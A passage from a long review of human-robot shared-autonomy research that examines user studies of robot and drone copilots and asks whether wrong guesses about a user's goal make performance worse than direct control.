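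Two newer experiments used real robot arms and included direct control as a condition. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues had 18 people move objects with a joystick. One copilot used a list of object positions, which the researchers made complete for some tests and incomplete or inaccurate for others. Another found the objects with a camera on the robot's wrist. The camera-based copilot did as well as the one with a correct list, and people using it took significantly less time and gave significantly less input than under direct control. When the list was wrong, the copilot that relied on it caused "large amounts of user frustration and hindered performance".

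The way that copilot measures confidence helps to explain the frustration:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × nearness

Agreement runs from −1, when the person pushes directly away from an object, to 1, when they push directly toward it. Nearness approaches 1 as the hand reaches the object. If the hand is almost touching a listed object and the person pushes directly away, the confidence is still about 0.4. Belsare and colleagues capped the copilot's share at 0.8, so people always kept some control. They mainly conclude that the camera-based copilot needed less time and effort than the alternatives. This doesn't by itself show that the misinformed copilot was worse than direct control.

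The other experiment, by Fu and colleagues, had 12 people do household tasks on a table with three copilots and with direct control. One of the copilots, an existing system called CASPER, uses a language model to guess the task and then carries it out automatically. In one scene, neither CASPER nor Fu and colleagues' own copilot had been given the skills needed for the tasks. But even in the scenes for which it had the skills, CASPER often guessed wrong, and people had to keep overriding it until it guessed correctly. One participant complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

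Fu and colleagues' own copilot matched direct control in success and completion time, and people spent less of that time steering. It was also faster than CASPER, so CASPER was probably slower than direct control. This evidence of harm is indirect, as in Zurek and colleagues' work. Participants told a third copilot, SAPS, their goal aloud, yet they found that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last. Resistance alone therefore doesn't show that a copilot has misjudged the goal.

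### Learning to steer around false goals

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short tested people in a situation where the copilot could never be right. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. Participants used a joystick to move the gripper above the table, pressed a button to lower it, and kept steering as it descended. The gripper closed at a fixed height, and participants kept the sweets if it caught a cup. Aronson and Short analysed results from 30 people, who each made eight attempts.

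The copilot's three possible goals formed a triangle around the two cups but included neither cup. The copilot pulled the arm toward the average of these goals, weighted by their probabilities. In the first round of four attempts, the person and the copilot shared control equally (w = 0.5), and people caught a cup in 42 of 120 attempts.

For the second round, Aronson and Short adjusted the difficulty based on each person's first-round result. They changed the arm's speed and the share of control, and turned the triangle of false goals to point the opposite way. The first-round results for each group in this table follow from the total of 42 and the seven people who had no success in that round.

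| First-round successes | People | First round, w = 0.5 | Second-round setting | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 9 of 64 | w = 0.8, half speed | 61 of 64 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 of 36 | w = 0.5, same speed | 16 of 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 of 20 | w = 0.2, 1.5 times the speed | 10 of 20 |

The group that had struggled most went from 14 to 95 percent success. The factor of 2w − 1 implies that at w = 0.8 a person can move toward their goal even when the copilot pulls the opposite way. But the arm was also slower, which made precise steering easier, and these people had already had four attempts, so it's unclear how much their larger share of control contributed. Regression to the mean could also account for some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain such a large change.

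The experiment had no condition without the copilot, so it doesn't directly measure harm. Still, people who had nearly always failed with equal shares of control nearly always succeeded when the copilot's share was smaller and the arm slower. This suggests that picking up a cup wasn't very difficult in itself, and that the false goals caused many of the first-round failures.

More surprisingly, people succeeded in half their attempts at w = 0.2, even though the copilot's command counted four times as much as theirs and the arm moved faster. The best participant succeeded in seven of eight attempts overall. Since nobody succeeded more than three times in the first round, this person must have caught a cup in all four attempts at w = 0.2.

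Participants' descriptions of their strategies help explain how. Several held the hand steady above a cup before lowering it, so they needed only small corrections on the way down. One person found that they didn't need to touch the joystick even when the robot shifted during the descent. These people had found balancing points like those in the mathematical analysis, although nobody had designed them into the system. Others began by moving the joystick around to see how the arm responded.

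These strategies were possible because both cups stood inside the triangle. At w = 0.2 and equal command speeds, nobody could have held the arm above a cup outside the triangle.

Participants improved slightly with practice. Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each round with the last two and found that successes rose from 60 to 69 out of 120, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.03). Thirteen people had one more success in the later attempts, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer. Many participants had watched others before their turn, so they may have begun with some idea of how the arm behaved.

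### What adaptation costs

These results cast doubt on simulations in which the pilot never changes strategy, at least for simple tasks. The passers-by moved the arm in two dimensions, saw the effect of each command immediately and could try again within a minute. Aronson and Short caution that people may not adapt as well in more complex tasks. A surgeon or someone driving a wheelchair on a busy pavement may not get several failed attempts to learn how a mistaken copilot behaves.

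Even successful adaptation takes time. Successful attempts lasted 29.9 seconds on average in the first round and 10.6 seconds in the second-round group with w = 0.8, even though that group consisted of the people who had done worst and their arm was moving at half speed. Some of the difference must come from practice, but the comparison suggests that people who overcame the false goals worked hard to do so, which a record of whether they caught the cup would not show on its own.

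What people learn may also stop working when the copilot changes. The nine people whose settings stayed the same caught 18 cups in the first round and 16 in the second, so the gain within each round didn't carry over, probably because turning the triangle had moved the balancing points. The numbers are small, but a software update that corrected some of a copilot's errors could likewise disrupt habits users had developed to cope with them.

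Adaptation can also make the person's goal harder to infer. In another experiment in the same paper, 24 people steered a spiked ball to pop bubbles on a screen. They played alone, with a copilot that shared control equally, and with a copilot that fully controlled the ball and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. Every bubble scored the same, so the help was useful, and people popped more bubbles as the copilot's control increased. With equal control, many people steered toward clusters and left the precise aiming to the copilot. When the copilot had full control, ten people reported pressing keys more or less at random, and eight reported giving very little input.

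Random key presses did no harm in a game where any bubble was an acceptable target. If one of these players had wanted a particular bubble, the copilot would have had almost no evidence about which one. The exploratory movements in the cup experiment pose a similar problem, because a copilot that treats every command as a step toward a goal will count them as evidence for a goal the person doesn't have.

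People can also adapt by giving up their own goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) deliberately encouraged this in an experiment with 51 people, who used a robot arm to clear bottles from a table. A person might steer toward the left bottle even though the right one was better, for example because the left one was too heavy. The joystick only provided evidence of what the person wanted and didn't move the arm directly.

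The copilot estimates how adaptable the person is, meaning how likely they are to switch to the robot's goal when they see it heading elsewhere. If the probability of switching is 30 percent at each step, only 17 percent of people will still hold to their own goal after five steps. If the person seems adaptable, the copilot keeps heading for the bottle it rates higher. Otherwise, it follows the person's choice. Without a penalty for disagreement, it would always go to its own preferred bottle, because the person couldn't stop it with the joystick.

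Nikolaidis and colleagues report that this copilot significantly improved the team's performance compared with one that always followed the person's preference, and that people's trust in it remained high. They did not set out to compare it with no help. The benefit depends on the copilot knowing which bottle is better. If it were mistaken, it would lead the most adaptable people to the wrong bottle, and a measure that counted the copilot's choice as correct would show an improvement.

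The passers-by had a clear reason to stick to their goal, since they kept the sweets only if they caught a cup. In everyday use, someone who wanted one bottle may accept a different one when the arm keeps moving toward it. An observer who recorded only whether the arm picked up a bottle would count that attempt as a success.

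## User studies in which the copilot made its own mistakes

The experiments with planted errors show the effect a wrong guess can have, but not how often a working copilot guesses wrong or whether its right guesses make up for the wrong ones. Studies in which the copilot does its own guessing are closer to everyday use. They are harder to interpret, though, because the copilot tends to misread people who steer badly, and those people would do worse than others anyway.

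A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a group of steady pilots and a group of shaky pilots make 100 attempts each. The steady group succeeds 90 percent of the time and the shaky group 40 percent, whatever the copilot does. The copilot misjudges the goal in 10 of the steady group's attempts and 50 of the shaky group's. Success is then 72 percent after a right guess and 48 percent after a wrong one, even though the guesses had no effect on success.

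Comparing assisted with unassisted attempts avoids this problem, but it measures the net effect of everything the copilot did, including its right guesses and its skill at steering. A large net benefit can therefore hide individual attempts that a wrong guess spoiled.

### A copilot that took over

Du and colleagues followed their Lunar Lander simulations with a test on 20 people, again comparing an ordinary copilot with one that had also received the empowerment bonus. Both copilots had trained for 500 rounds with a simulated laggy pilot, and they kept learning while each participant flew 50 rounds with each. This design lets a copilot adjust to the person, but the results include rounds in which it was still learning.

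Participants landed successfully in 17 percent of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one that had the bonus (p < 0.0001). The researchers balanced the order of the two copilots and didn't tell participants how they differed, so practice and expectations are unlikely to explain the gap.

In one recorded flight with the ordinary copilot, the person tried to move right, but the copilot took over and swung the craft left, away from the landing site. This looks like a wrong guess about the site, though a copilot that hadn't yet learned to fly could have done the same. In another flight, the copilot didn't slow the craft enough for it to land on its legs, which could happen even if the copilot had guessed the site correctly. Du and colleagues don't report how often each kind of failure happened.

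The bonus seems to have helped by making the craft easier to fly. Participants said the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but reduced their control of the side engines. Most people could use the extra time to aim for a site on the left or right, even with less sideways control.

The comparison had no condition without a copilot, so the 17 percent could be better or worse than participants would have done alone. They flew 25 practice rounds beforehand, but the paper gives no success rate for those rounds. The beginners in McMahan and colleagues' experiment landed 14 percent of the time alone, but they flew a different version of the game with different controls, so their rate is a poor baseline for the 17 percent.

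Participants' ratings don't establish whether the ordinary copilot improved their performance either, because they had no scored flights of their own for comparison. They evidently found it both helpful and intrusive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 5.6 for having increased their performance and 5.35 for often overriding useful commands. The copilot with the bonus averaged 6.4 and 4.5.

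Ratings of having enough control rose from 3.6 to 4.7 with the bonus. That difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.025), but not after the researchers corrected for asking several questions (p = 0.175). The only difference that remained significant was that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

### Safe landings in the wrong place

In a study by McMahan and colleagues, eight people who had never played before flew 90 rounds without assistance, 90 with a diffusion copilot that was always active, and 90 with IDA, which lets the same copilot act only when its command is better than the pilot's for every possible landing site. Nobody knew which mode was on. The table shows how the flights ended, in percent.

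| Mode | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Constant copilot | 68.2 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| IDA | 91.7 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The constant copilot's rate of landings on target was 23.5 points below IDA's but 54.2 points above that of people flying alone.

The closest measure of wrong guesses in this experiment is the number of safe landings outside the flags. People flying alone made one or two in 720 flights. With the constant copilot they made about 100, or 17 percent of all their safe landings. The copilot probably misjudged the site in many of these flights. But in some, the person may have been drifting off course anyway and would have crashed without help, so the off-target landing was an improvement.

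The timeouts are harder to interpret. The craft could hover until time runs out because the copilot pulls toward one site while the person steers toward another, or because the copilot is too cautious about landing.

The averages don't show whether the copilot spoiled any flights that would have gone well. People flying alone landed on target in only 14 percent of flights, so the copilot can't have spoiled much more than that share, and it rescued several times as many. But all eight participants were beginners with very little success to lose, unlike the simulated expert, which did worse with the same kind of help.

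Under IDA, off-target landings disappeared and only about one flight ran out of time. IDA intervened mostly at the start of a flight, when the game gives the craft a random push, and at touchdown. Levelling the craft at those moments is useful wherever the person wants to land. In between, when a wrong guess about the landing site would matter, people mostly steered for themselves.

Averages can also hide a person who did worse, but the statistical test gives some reassurance here. McMahan and colleagues compared IDA with flying alone using a test that ranks the differences between paired results, and they report p < 0.01. If the test was two-sided and used one average per person, a p-value that low is possible with eight people only if all eight did better with IDA. The same reasoning applies to their comparison of IDA with the constant copilot.

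The participants probably differed a good deal in skill. The paper reports a standard error of 16.8 points for unassisted success, but that is too large for eight people averaging 14 percent, so the figure is presumably a standard deviation. If so, some people must have hardly ever landed while others landed fairly often. It would have been useful to see whether the more skilled participants gained as much from the constant copilot as the others.

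IDA allowed more crashes than the constant copilot, 8.2 percent against 3.6, because it leaves people in charge more of the time, and a command can lead to trouble and still be the best one for some landing site. If a crash is exactly as bad as any other failure, IDA does far better. If a crash is more than about six times as bad as a timeout or a landing in the wrong place, the constant copilot does better on these averages, and the operator of an expensive drone might well prefer it.

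Practice may have slightly improved IDA's results. Each participant completed three sequences of three blocks, which McMahan and colleagues list as unassisted, constant copilot and IDA. If the blocks always came in that order, participants had a little more experience each time they reached IDA. Because they went through the sequence three times, practice could hardly explain the 78-point difference between IDA and flying alone, but it could contribute to the gap between the two copilots.

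Participants rated IDA above the constant copilot for ease, control and the influence of their own inputs. They rated that influence about the same with IDA as when flying alone.

### Waiting for a confident guess

A copilot can also avoid wrong guesses by withholding help until its prediction is confident enough. The blending copilot in the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues worked this way, and its predictor's confidence was too low for 69 percent of the execution time. The experiment compared it with hindsight optimization, which doesn't wait for a confident prediction.

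Bites on a plate are unusually hard goals to tell apart. Suppose two of them lie 4 centimetres apart and the fork is 30 centimetres above the plate. The directions to the two bites differ by less than 8 degrees, and an imprecise push on a joystick can easily obscure that difference. If the joystick is in a mode that only raises or lowers the fork, no push can indicate which bite the person wants. It was therefore reasonable for a predictor to remain uncertain under these conditions.

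Blending did not significantly improve success or time compared with direct control. The copilot was inactive for more than two-thirds of the task, so one would expect its effect to be small. Its help could still have hurt performance in some attempts, with gains in others offsetting the losses.

Hindsight optimization reached goals faster than the methods that predict first and help afterwards, and it needed less input from the person. However, it could pull the fork back to a wrong spot. An error of a centimetre or two can decide whether a fork spears the food, so a person may make a final correction, which the copilot may then undo. This could happen even if the copilot guessed the right bite but had its position slightly wrong.

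Javdani and colleagues also compared hindsight optimization with blending in a grasping experiment. People again worked faster and gave less input with hindsight optimization, but their ratings were mixed because some valued control over speed. Both conditions involved help, so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone would have preferred no help.

### Better guesses and their untested cost

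Whether a copilot should wait depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, write that help toward the wrong goal "could be worse than providing no assistance". In their discussion, they say this is "most often" the case. They cite nothing for either statement, and their experiments don't test either one.

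The copilot they built makes the worry reasonable. It steers with a potential field, which attracts the arm to the predicted goal and repels it from every other goal. A wrong guess therefore pulls the arm toward the wrong object and pushes it away from the right one. The copilot's share of control can reach 70 percent, which leaves the person with w = 0.3. At that share, if the two commands are equally fast and directly opposed, the arm moves away from the person's goal at 40 percent of the person's unassisted speed.

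The copilot starts to help when the probability of the most likely goal exceeds that of the runner-up by 30 percentage points. With two goals, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 65 percent. With four, it could have only 47.5 percent and the others 17.5 percent each, so the copilot could start helping with a guess that is more likely wrong than right. The copilot's share of control is well below its maximum at that point, but when there are many objects on the table, it can act on a less certain guess than a 30-point gap suggests.

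The method has a good defence against getting stuck. At every step, it assumes a 10 percent chance that the person has switched to another goal:

probability before the new command = 0.9 × old probability of this goal + 0.1 × (probability that switches from other goals lead here)

Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and each command toward A doubles the odds that A is the goal. The probability of A then levels off at about 90 percent, however long the person keeps going. Two commands of the same strength toward B are enough to make B more likely than A, compared with seven for the copilot with a fading memory in the earlier example. However, the copilot can never become very sure of a goal from commands of this strength, even when the person doesn't intend to change it.

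Jain and Argall also average the observations over two seconds, partly to keep small corrective movements from swinging the estimate back and forth. This may make the copilot less likely to mistake braking for a move toward another goal, but only if the braking is brief.

They first tested how well people can guess a goal from a robot's movements. Twelve people watched a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had made with a joystick, in scenes with two to four objects. In eight of these, the expert had changed goals partway through. The observers named the object they thought the arm was heading for, and could change their answer at any time or say they weren't sure.

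The task was hard for the human observers. They were right more often than wrong, but they spent a good deal of time undecided. Jain and Argall's main algorithm, which combines the arm's distance from each object with the direction of the joystick commands, was right for more of the time than the observers were. Jain and Argall take the observers' caution as a lesson for assistive robots, given the harm that wrong help can do. But the observers weren't helping anyone, and they faced no penalty for wrong or late answers. Their caution shows how people respond to ambiguous movements, but it doesn't measure the harm of acting on a bad guess.

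Designers have to choose between earlier predictions and fewer wrong ones, as the comparison between algorithms illustrates. One simple method, which assumes that the nearest object is the goal, stayed uncertain until near the end of most movements. It was therefore both right and wrong for a smaller share of the time than any other method. Another method, which used the whole path so far, reached a confident prediction earlier and was both right and wrong more often. When the person changed goals, it was often wrong with high confidence. A score that counts only correct predictions would rank the second method above the first, even though the first is better if wrong help does enough harm.

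The same 12 people, none of whom had operated a robot arm before, then fetched objects, poured and placed things in a dish rack. They did each task without help and repeated it with two versions of the researchers' copilot. The simpler version used only distance, and the fuller one also used the joystick commands. People were significantly faster with either version than without help (p < 0.001) and switched joystick modes less often. They were also faster with the fuller version than with the simpler one (p < 0.05).

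These results are evidence against this copilot having done net harm, but the order of the trials weakens that evidence. Everyone worked without help first, then with the simpler version and then with the fuller one. Novices get faster with practice, and practice alone would have produced the same ranking.

The experiment could have directly tested the effect of a wrong guess. In one additional trial for each task, the person changed goals partway through and pressed a button to mark the change. Just after that, the copilot must have been helping toward the old goal, or at least favouring it. Jain and Argall report that both versions recovered early enough for the assistance to improve performance. This suggests that later help can still be useful after a brief wrong guess, though the same doubt about practice applies.

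The nearest-object and whole-path methods never controlled the arm. They only made predictions while people worked without assistance, so their mistakes affected no one. A trial in which each algorithm provided the assistance would have come closer to measuring how much wrong guesses hurt users, because the copilots would have differed mainly in how often, and how confidently, they were wrong.

### Copilots built on large pretrained models

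Large pretrained models can recognise many more objects and tasks than a designer could list in advance, but they still make wrong guesses. CASPER takes over the whole task once it has guessed the user's goal, and in the household experiment by Fu and colleagues, it kept interrupting people with wrong guesses.

In *Casper* (2025), Liu, Shah and colleagues reported that people performed better with their copilot, CASPER, than with direct control, and with less mental effort. Fu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, but they tested the system on their own choice of tasks and language model, so both results may be right. How often such a copilot guesses the user's goal correctly depends heavily on the language model it uses and on how many plausible tasks a scene offers.

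When a copilot takes over the whole task, each guess matters more. If the guess is wrong, the person has waited for the model's prediction and must then notice that the arm is doing the wrong thing, stop it and perhaps undo what it has done. If a right guess saved 12 seconds and a wrong one wasted 5, three wrong guesses before the right one would more than cancel the benefit. Fu and colleagues measured how long CASPER and their own copilot spent helping relative to how long the language model spent inferring goals, and CASPER's ratio was worse.

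Their own copilot helps only when its best guess of the user's goal has a probability above 80 percent. It never has more than a tenth of the control, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. This small share may also be why the copilot saved people effort but tasks took about as long as under direct control.

SAPS blends the person's movements with those of a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. People felt that SAPS resisted them even though they had told it their goal. The resistance probably came from poor movements, or from movements that suited the goal but not the way the person wanted to reach it. The researchers had trained the model further on demonstrations of the tasks in two of the scenes. In the third scene, for which the model had no such training, people finished about 67 percent of tasks within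 the 90-second limit.

With Fu and colleagues' own copilot, people finished every task in that scene by their third attempt. They repeated the tasks only with this copilot, though, so the comparison is between a third attempt and a first. By the third attempt, both the copilot and the people had learned from the earlier ones. On the first attempt, the copilot had no relevant skills, and users had to steer through the whole task themselves.

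The final rankings bear more directly on harm. Eight of the 12 participants ranked SAPS last of four options, below direct control, so they would rather have had no help than its help. Eleven preferred the researchers' own copilot and one preferred direct control, so nobody ranked CASPER or SAPS first. These preferences don't measure performance, but people who can switch a copilot off will act on them.

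### When the pilot's signal is weak

Nearly all of these participants were able-bodied and used a working joystick. Many of the people who need assistive arms have much less motor control and more limited input devices. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, notes that the more severe a person's impairment, the harder it is to operate the machines meant to help. The dissertation extends the intent recognition experiments to people with motor impairments and to a sip-and-puff device, which the user controls by breathing in and out through a straw. It also fits the rationality number β to each person, and reports that this gave better predictions than a value fitted to someone else. A copilot designed as if everyone steers equally well will give too much weight to some people's commands and too little to others'.

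In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes, which require no surgery but pick up a noisy signal. A participant with paralysis moved a cursor to targets and hit them at 3.9 times the rate with a copilot as without one. With a second copilot, the same person used a robotic arm to move blocks to specified places, which they could not do alone.

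A simple calculation shows why a copilot can help so much even if it is often wrong. Suppose a target lies 100 steps to the left or right, and the interface reads the person's intended direction correctly 60 percent of the time. Without help, the cursor moves toward the target in six steps out of ten and away from it in the other four. Its net progress is one step for every five taken on average, so reaching the target takes about 500 steps.

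Suppose a copilot watches the first 20 commands, each of which shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and then heads for the more likely target at full speed. It will favour the wrong target about 13 percent of the time and be undecided another 12 percent. When it is right, the whole journey takes fewer than 120 steps. Even if a wrong start added another 100 steps, the person would still finish far sooner than without help. A skilled pilot whose commands always came through correctly would need only 100 steps alone, so the same copilot could not help and might make things worse.

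A low unassisted baseline also limits the measurable harm. If someone hits 5 percent of targets alone, a copilot can lower their hit rate by at most 5 percentage points. The loss may still matter to the person, particularly if a robot arm knocks over a drink they would never have touched.

The same weak signal makes it hard for the person to overcome a copilot's wrong guess. In the example, the person's commands amount to only a fifth of full speed in the intended direction. If the copilot drives steadily toward the wrong target at full speed, a person whose share of control, w, is 0.83 can only hold the cursor still on average until the copilot changes its guess. A pilot whose commands all come through could do the same with a w of 0.5.

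## Experiments in which the copilot shows its guess

People can correct a wrong guess sooner if they know about it. When they have to work out the guess from how the machine moves, they may let go of the stick too soon because they miss a mistake at first, as with the arm that could have been heading for either the tissue or the cup. They may also keep steering after the copilot has guessed right, which wastes effort and may change the guess.

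Researchers have tried three ways of making the copilot's guess clear: presenting it on a screen or by voice, moving the arm in a way that makes sense for only one goal, and using forces to make the machine easier to move toward the guessed goal. To show that any of these reduces harm, an experiment would have to measure what happens specifically after wrong guesses and compare it with the same task done without a copilot. Some experiments have done one or the other, but none so far has done both.

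### How much to show

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people used joysticks to steer a robot arm with the camera-based copilot that Belsare and colleagues had developed earlier. The copilot guessed and helped in the same way throughout, and only the display changed. The sparse visual display put a box around the most likely object on a tablet. The rich visual display put boxes around all the candidates, with labels, percentages and colours from red to green. The sparse auditory display named the most likely object whenever the guess changed, and the rich auditory display read out the confidence for every candidate above 40 percent. Participants also used the copilot without a display and steered the arm without the copilot.

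Participants put groceries on shelves, and then sorted three of six objects on a cluttered table into recycling bins in a fixed order. In both tasks, all four displays significantly increased the share of time the copilot's guess was right and significantly reduced the number of times it changed. The researchers interpret this as faster convergence on a stable shared intent, though they didn't measure how long convergence took. Fewer changes alone wouldn't show that the copilot did better, since a copilot stuck on the wrong object never changes its guess, but here the guess was also right more of the time. The copilot inferred goals the same way in every condition, so people must have steered differently when they knew its guess.

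This is good evidence that a display shortens the time the copilot's guess stays wrong, but not that it prevents harm. The study doesn't report success rates or completion times, and its objective comparisons leave out direct control, where there is no guess to assess.

The four displays didn't differ significantly on either measure, so the extra detail had no detectable benefit. Participants' preferences did depend on the amount of detail and on the task. The table shows the percentage of participants who preferred each option.

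| Option | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 4 | 8 |
| Copilot, no display | 8 | 4 |
| Sparse auditory | 12 | 16 |
| Rich auditory | 0 | 8 |
| Sparse visual | 24 | 48 |
| Rich visual | 52 | 16 |

Trust rose significantly only with the sparse visual display in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. To correct the copilot, a person mainly needs to know whether the marked object is the right one. The percentages are easy to read on a tidy table, and some people liked seeing them. On a cluttered table they add more to look at, and one participant ignored them altogether. Speech is harder to ignore, and when the copilot's guess kept changing, the rich auditory display kept speaking. One person found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

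### The cost in attention

Information on a screen helps users only when they are looking at it. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this limitation by giving ten people a second task while they shared control of a robot arm. The participants had to follow a moving target with a mouse, on a screen placed so that they couldn't watch it and the robot at once. The study compared four displays: probabilities and text alerts on the same screen as the target, coloured paths to the likely goals in an augmented-reality headset, a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the copilot needed guidance, and the headset and wristband together.

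People scored significantly higher in the game when they wore the wristband, with or without the headset. The headset alone didn't significantly reduce their steering time compared with the screen, but the headset and wristband together reduced it compared with all three alternatives. Showing people the guess visually apparently frees little of their attention if they have to keep checking it.

The wristband has a blind spot, however. It signals when this quantity exceeds a threshold:

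expected loss = sum over goals of probability of the goal × (best Q-value for that goal − Q-value of the copilot's action for that goal)

With the invented Q-values from the earlier hindsight optimization example, the expected loss is 0.3 when the copilot gives goal A a probability of 60 percent and moves forward, but 0.002 when it gives A 99.9 percent and turns left. A copilot that is confidently wrong would therefore send no alert. Halfway through one task, Mullen and colleagues made the copilot forget what it had learned, which tests how people respond to an uncertain copilot but not to a mistaken one. Every condition included a display, so the study can't show whether any display was better than none.

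Lights on the machine avoid the need for a separate screen. Backman et al. (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, fitted a drone with red and green lights. They trained its copilot with simulated pilots, some of whom eased off the controls at a red light and went ahead with a photograph or landing at a green one. The lights cut real pilots' inspection time by about a fifth. But they don't show which platform the copilot has inferred, so a pilot could ease off at a red light while the drone headed for the wrong platform.

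*SUBTA* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve people built block structures with a two-armed robot. They completed 55.6 percent of the structures under direct control, 69.7 percent with help in grasping and placing blocks, and 75 percent when the system also highlighted the predicted next block and where it should go. Adding the highlighting significantly improved accuracy but did not significantly change mental workload. But the highlighting also served as building instructions, which would be useful even if the copilot never misjudged the user's goal.

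### Intervening and yielding

Ideally, people who can see the copilot's guess would steer more when it is wrong and let go when it is right. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern from two experiments. Online, 25 people watched a robot arm start to move among three objects, then chose whether to direct it toward a green square or let it continue. In the laboratory, ten people steered a real robot arm to a green cube. Everyone did the task with and without a display of the probability the copilot gave each object of being the goal.

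The published statistics support only part of that conclusion. With the display, online participants more often let the arm continue, and laboratory participants gave significantly less joystick input. Neither comparison separates the copilot's right guesses from its wrong ones. A display that just made people more passive could produce the same results, and would do harm whenever the copilot was wrong. In the laboratory, trials ended only when the arm reached the correct cube, so accepting a wrong one saved no effort. But the statistical test appears to treat three trials from each of the ten people as 30 independent results, which overstates the evidence.

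*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) found that people may need to see more than the goal before they let go of the controls. All 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets and grasped objects with a robot arm. One group saw nothing of the copilot's plans, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and the third saw the sphere and the arm's planned path. The groups kept their hands off the controls for 33, 39 and 58 percent of the movement, and only the third group differed significantly from the first. An arm sometimes has to move away from an object before grasping it, and someone who sees only the goal may take this for a mistake.

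When the copilot had at least half the control, people gave fewer commands than under direct control. They always used direct control first, so practice may account for some of the difference. The display with the path made the arm's behaviour seem more predictable, but it didn't significantly improve usability ratings. Brooks and Szafir don't report whether people let go more often when the guess was right, so greater acceptance could have included accepting wrong guesses.

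With about nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from showing the goal alone. Small samples are common in this field. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that studies with more than two participants had a median of ten.

### What a push means once the guess is visible

If a display changes how people steer, the copilot should interpret their steering differently. Hoegerman and colleagues therefore changed its model of the user. In the old model, the cost of a push for someone who wants a particular goal is

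cost = change in distance to the goal + size of the push

In the new model, effort costs more when the display already shows that goal as likely:

cost = change in distance to the goal + probability shown for the goal × size of the push

Both costs go into the usual noisily rational model. Suppose the hand is between two cups, the display gives the left cup 90 percent and the right cup 10 percent, and β is 1. The person pushes one unit to the right. The old model multiplies the odds on the right cup by 7.4, which leaves the left cup slightly more likely. The new model multiplies them by 16.4, which makes the right cup more likely. If the person pushes left instead, the new model multiplies the odds on the left cup by only 3.3, compared with 7.4 in the old model, because someone who could see that the copilot agreed would have little reason to push.

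The new model corrects wrong guesses faster, but it also gives more than twice as much weight to misleading input. For example, the person might pull back only to slow an arm that is correctly heading for the left cup.

Letting go of the stick doesn't change the probabilities under this formula, because a push of size zero fits every goal equally well. But a separate rule raises the copilot's share of control, up to a limit, for as long as the stick is idle. This is useful if the person has let go because the guess is right, but if they have merely looked away, it gives more control to a copilot that may be wrong.

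Twelve people did three kitchen tasks with the new method, the old copilot, and the old copilot with a display. They gave significantly less input with the new method on every task, and rated it higher for control and for predicting their goals. Some of the reduction in input may come from the rule about letting go. The test had no direct-control condition and no separate results for wrong guesses, so it shows that the new method took less effort than the other copilots, but not that it did less harm.

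### Legible motion

An arm can also reveal the guess by the path it takes. A movement is legible if an observer can tell from it which goal the arm is heading for. The copilot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* calculates this at each step:

legibility = log-likelihood of the movement for the guessed goal − highest log-likelihood for any other goal

The likelihoods come from the noisily rational model of the user. The copilot then picks the movement with the highest sum of closeness to the guessed goal and λ × legibility, where λ sets how much legibility counts.

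Suppose cups A and B lie 10 degrees apart as seen from the hand. If the hand moves 1 centimetre straight toward A, it also gets 0.985 centimetres closer to B, a difference of 0.015 centimetres. If it instead heads 20 degrees to the side of A, away from B, each centimetre brings it 0.94 centimetres closer to A and 0.87 closer to B. The difference is then about five times as large, but the hand approaches A 6 percent more slowly.

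Twenty people tested the method in a simulation with two goals close together. The program paused halfway through each trial so that participants could report whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they said the robot had understood them in 38 percent of trials and named the inferred goal correctly in 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With moderate legibility both figures were 96 percent, and with high legibility both were 99 percent. Some participants found the most legible motion too assertive.

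Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their control effort by 27 percent and lengthened the task by 12 percent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. People didn't have to look away from the arm to read the signal, but neither experiment measured attention.

These results mainly concern right guesses. People almost always said that the legible copilot had understood them, so they can't have noticed many mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test confident wrong guesses, and that legible motion with a large share of control could make such a guess harder to ignore. Their copilot can reduce the user's share to 0.2 when it is confident and near the guessed goal. At that share, a person can see the mistake clearly and still be unable to push the arm the other way at equal speed. Without a direct-control condition,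 the results can't show whether that ever left people worse off than working alone.

*Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) describes a copilot that also uses motion to teach people, adjusting the arm's path to show which joystick inputs would convey a goal most clearly. This could prevent some of the wrong guesses that legible motion reveals.

### Forces that inform and steer

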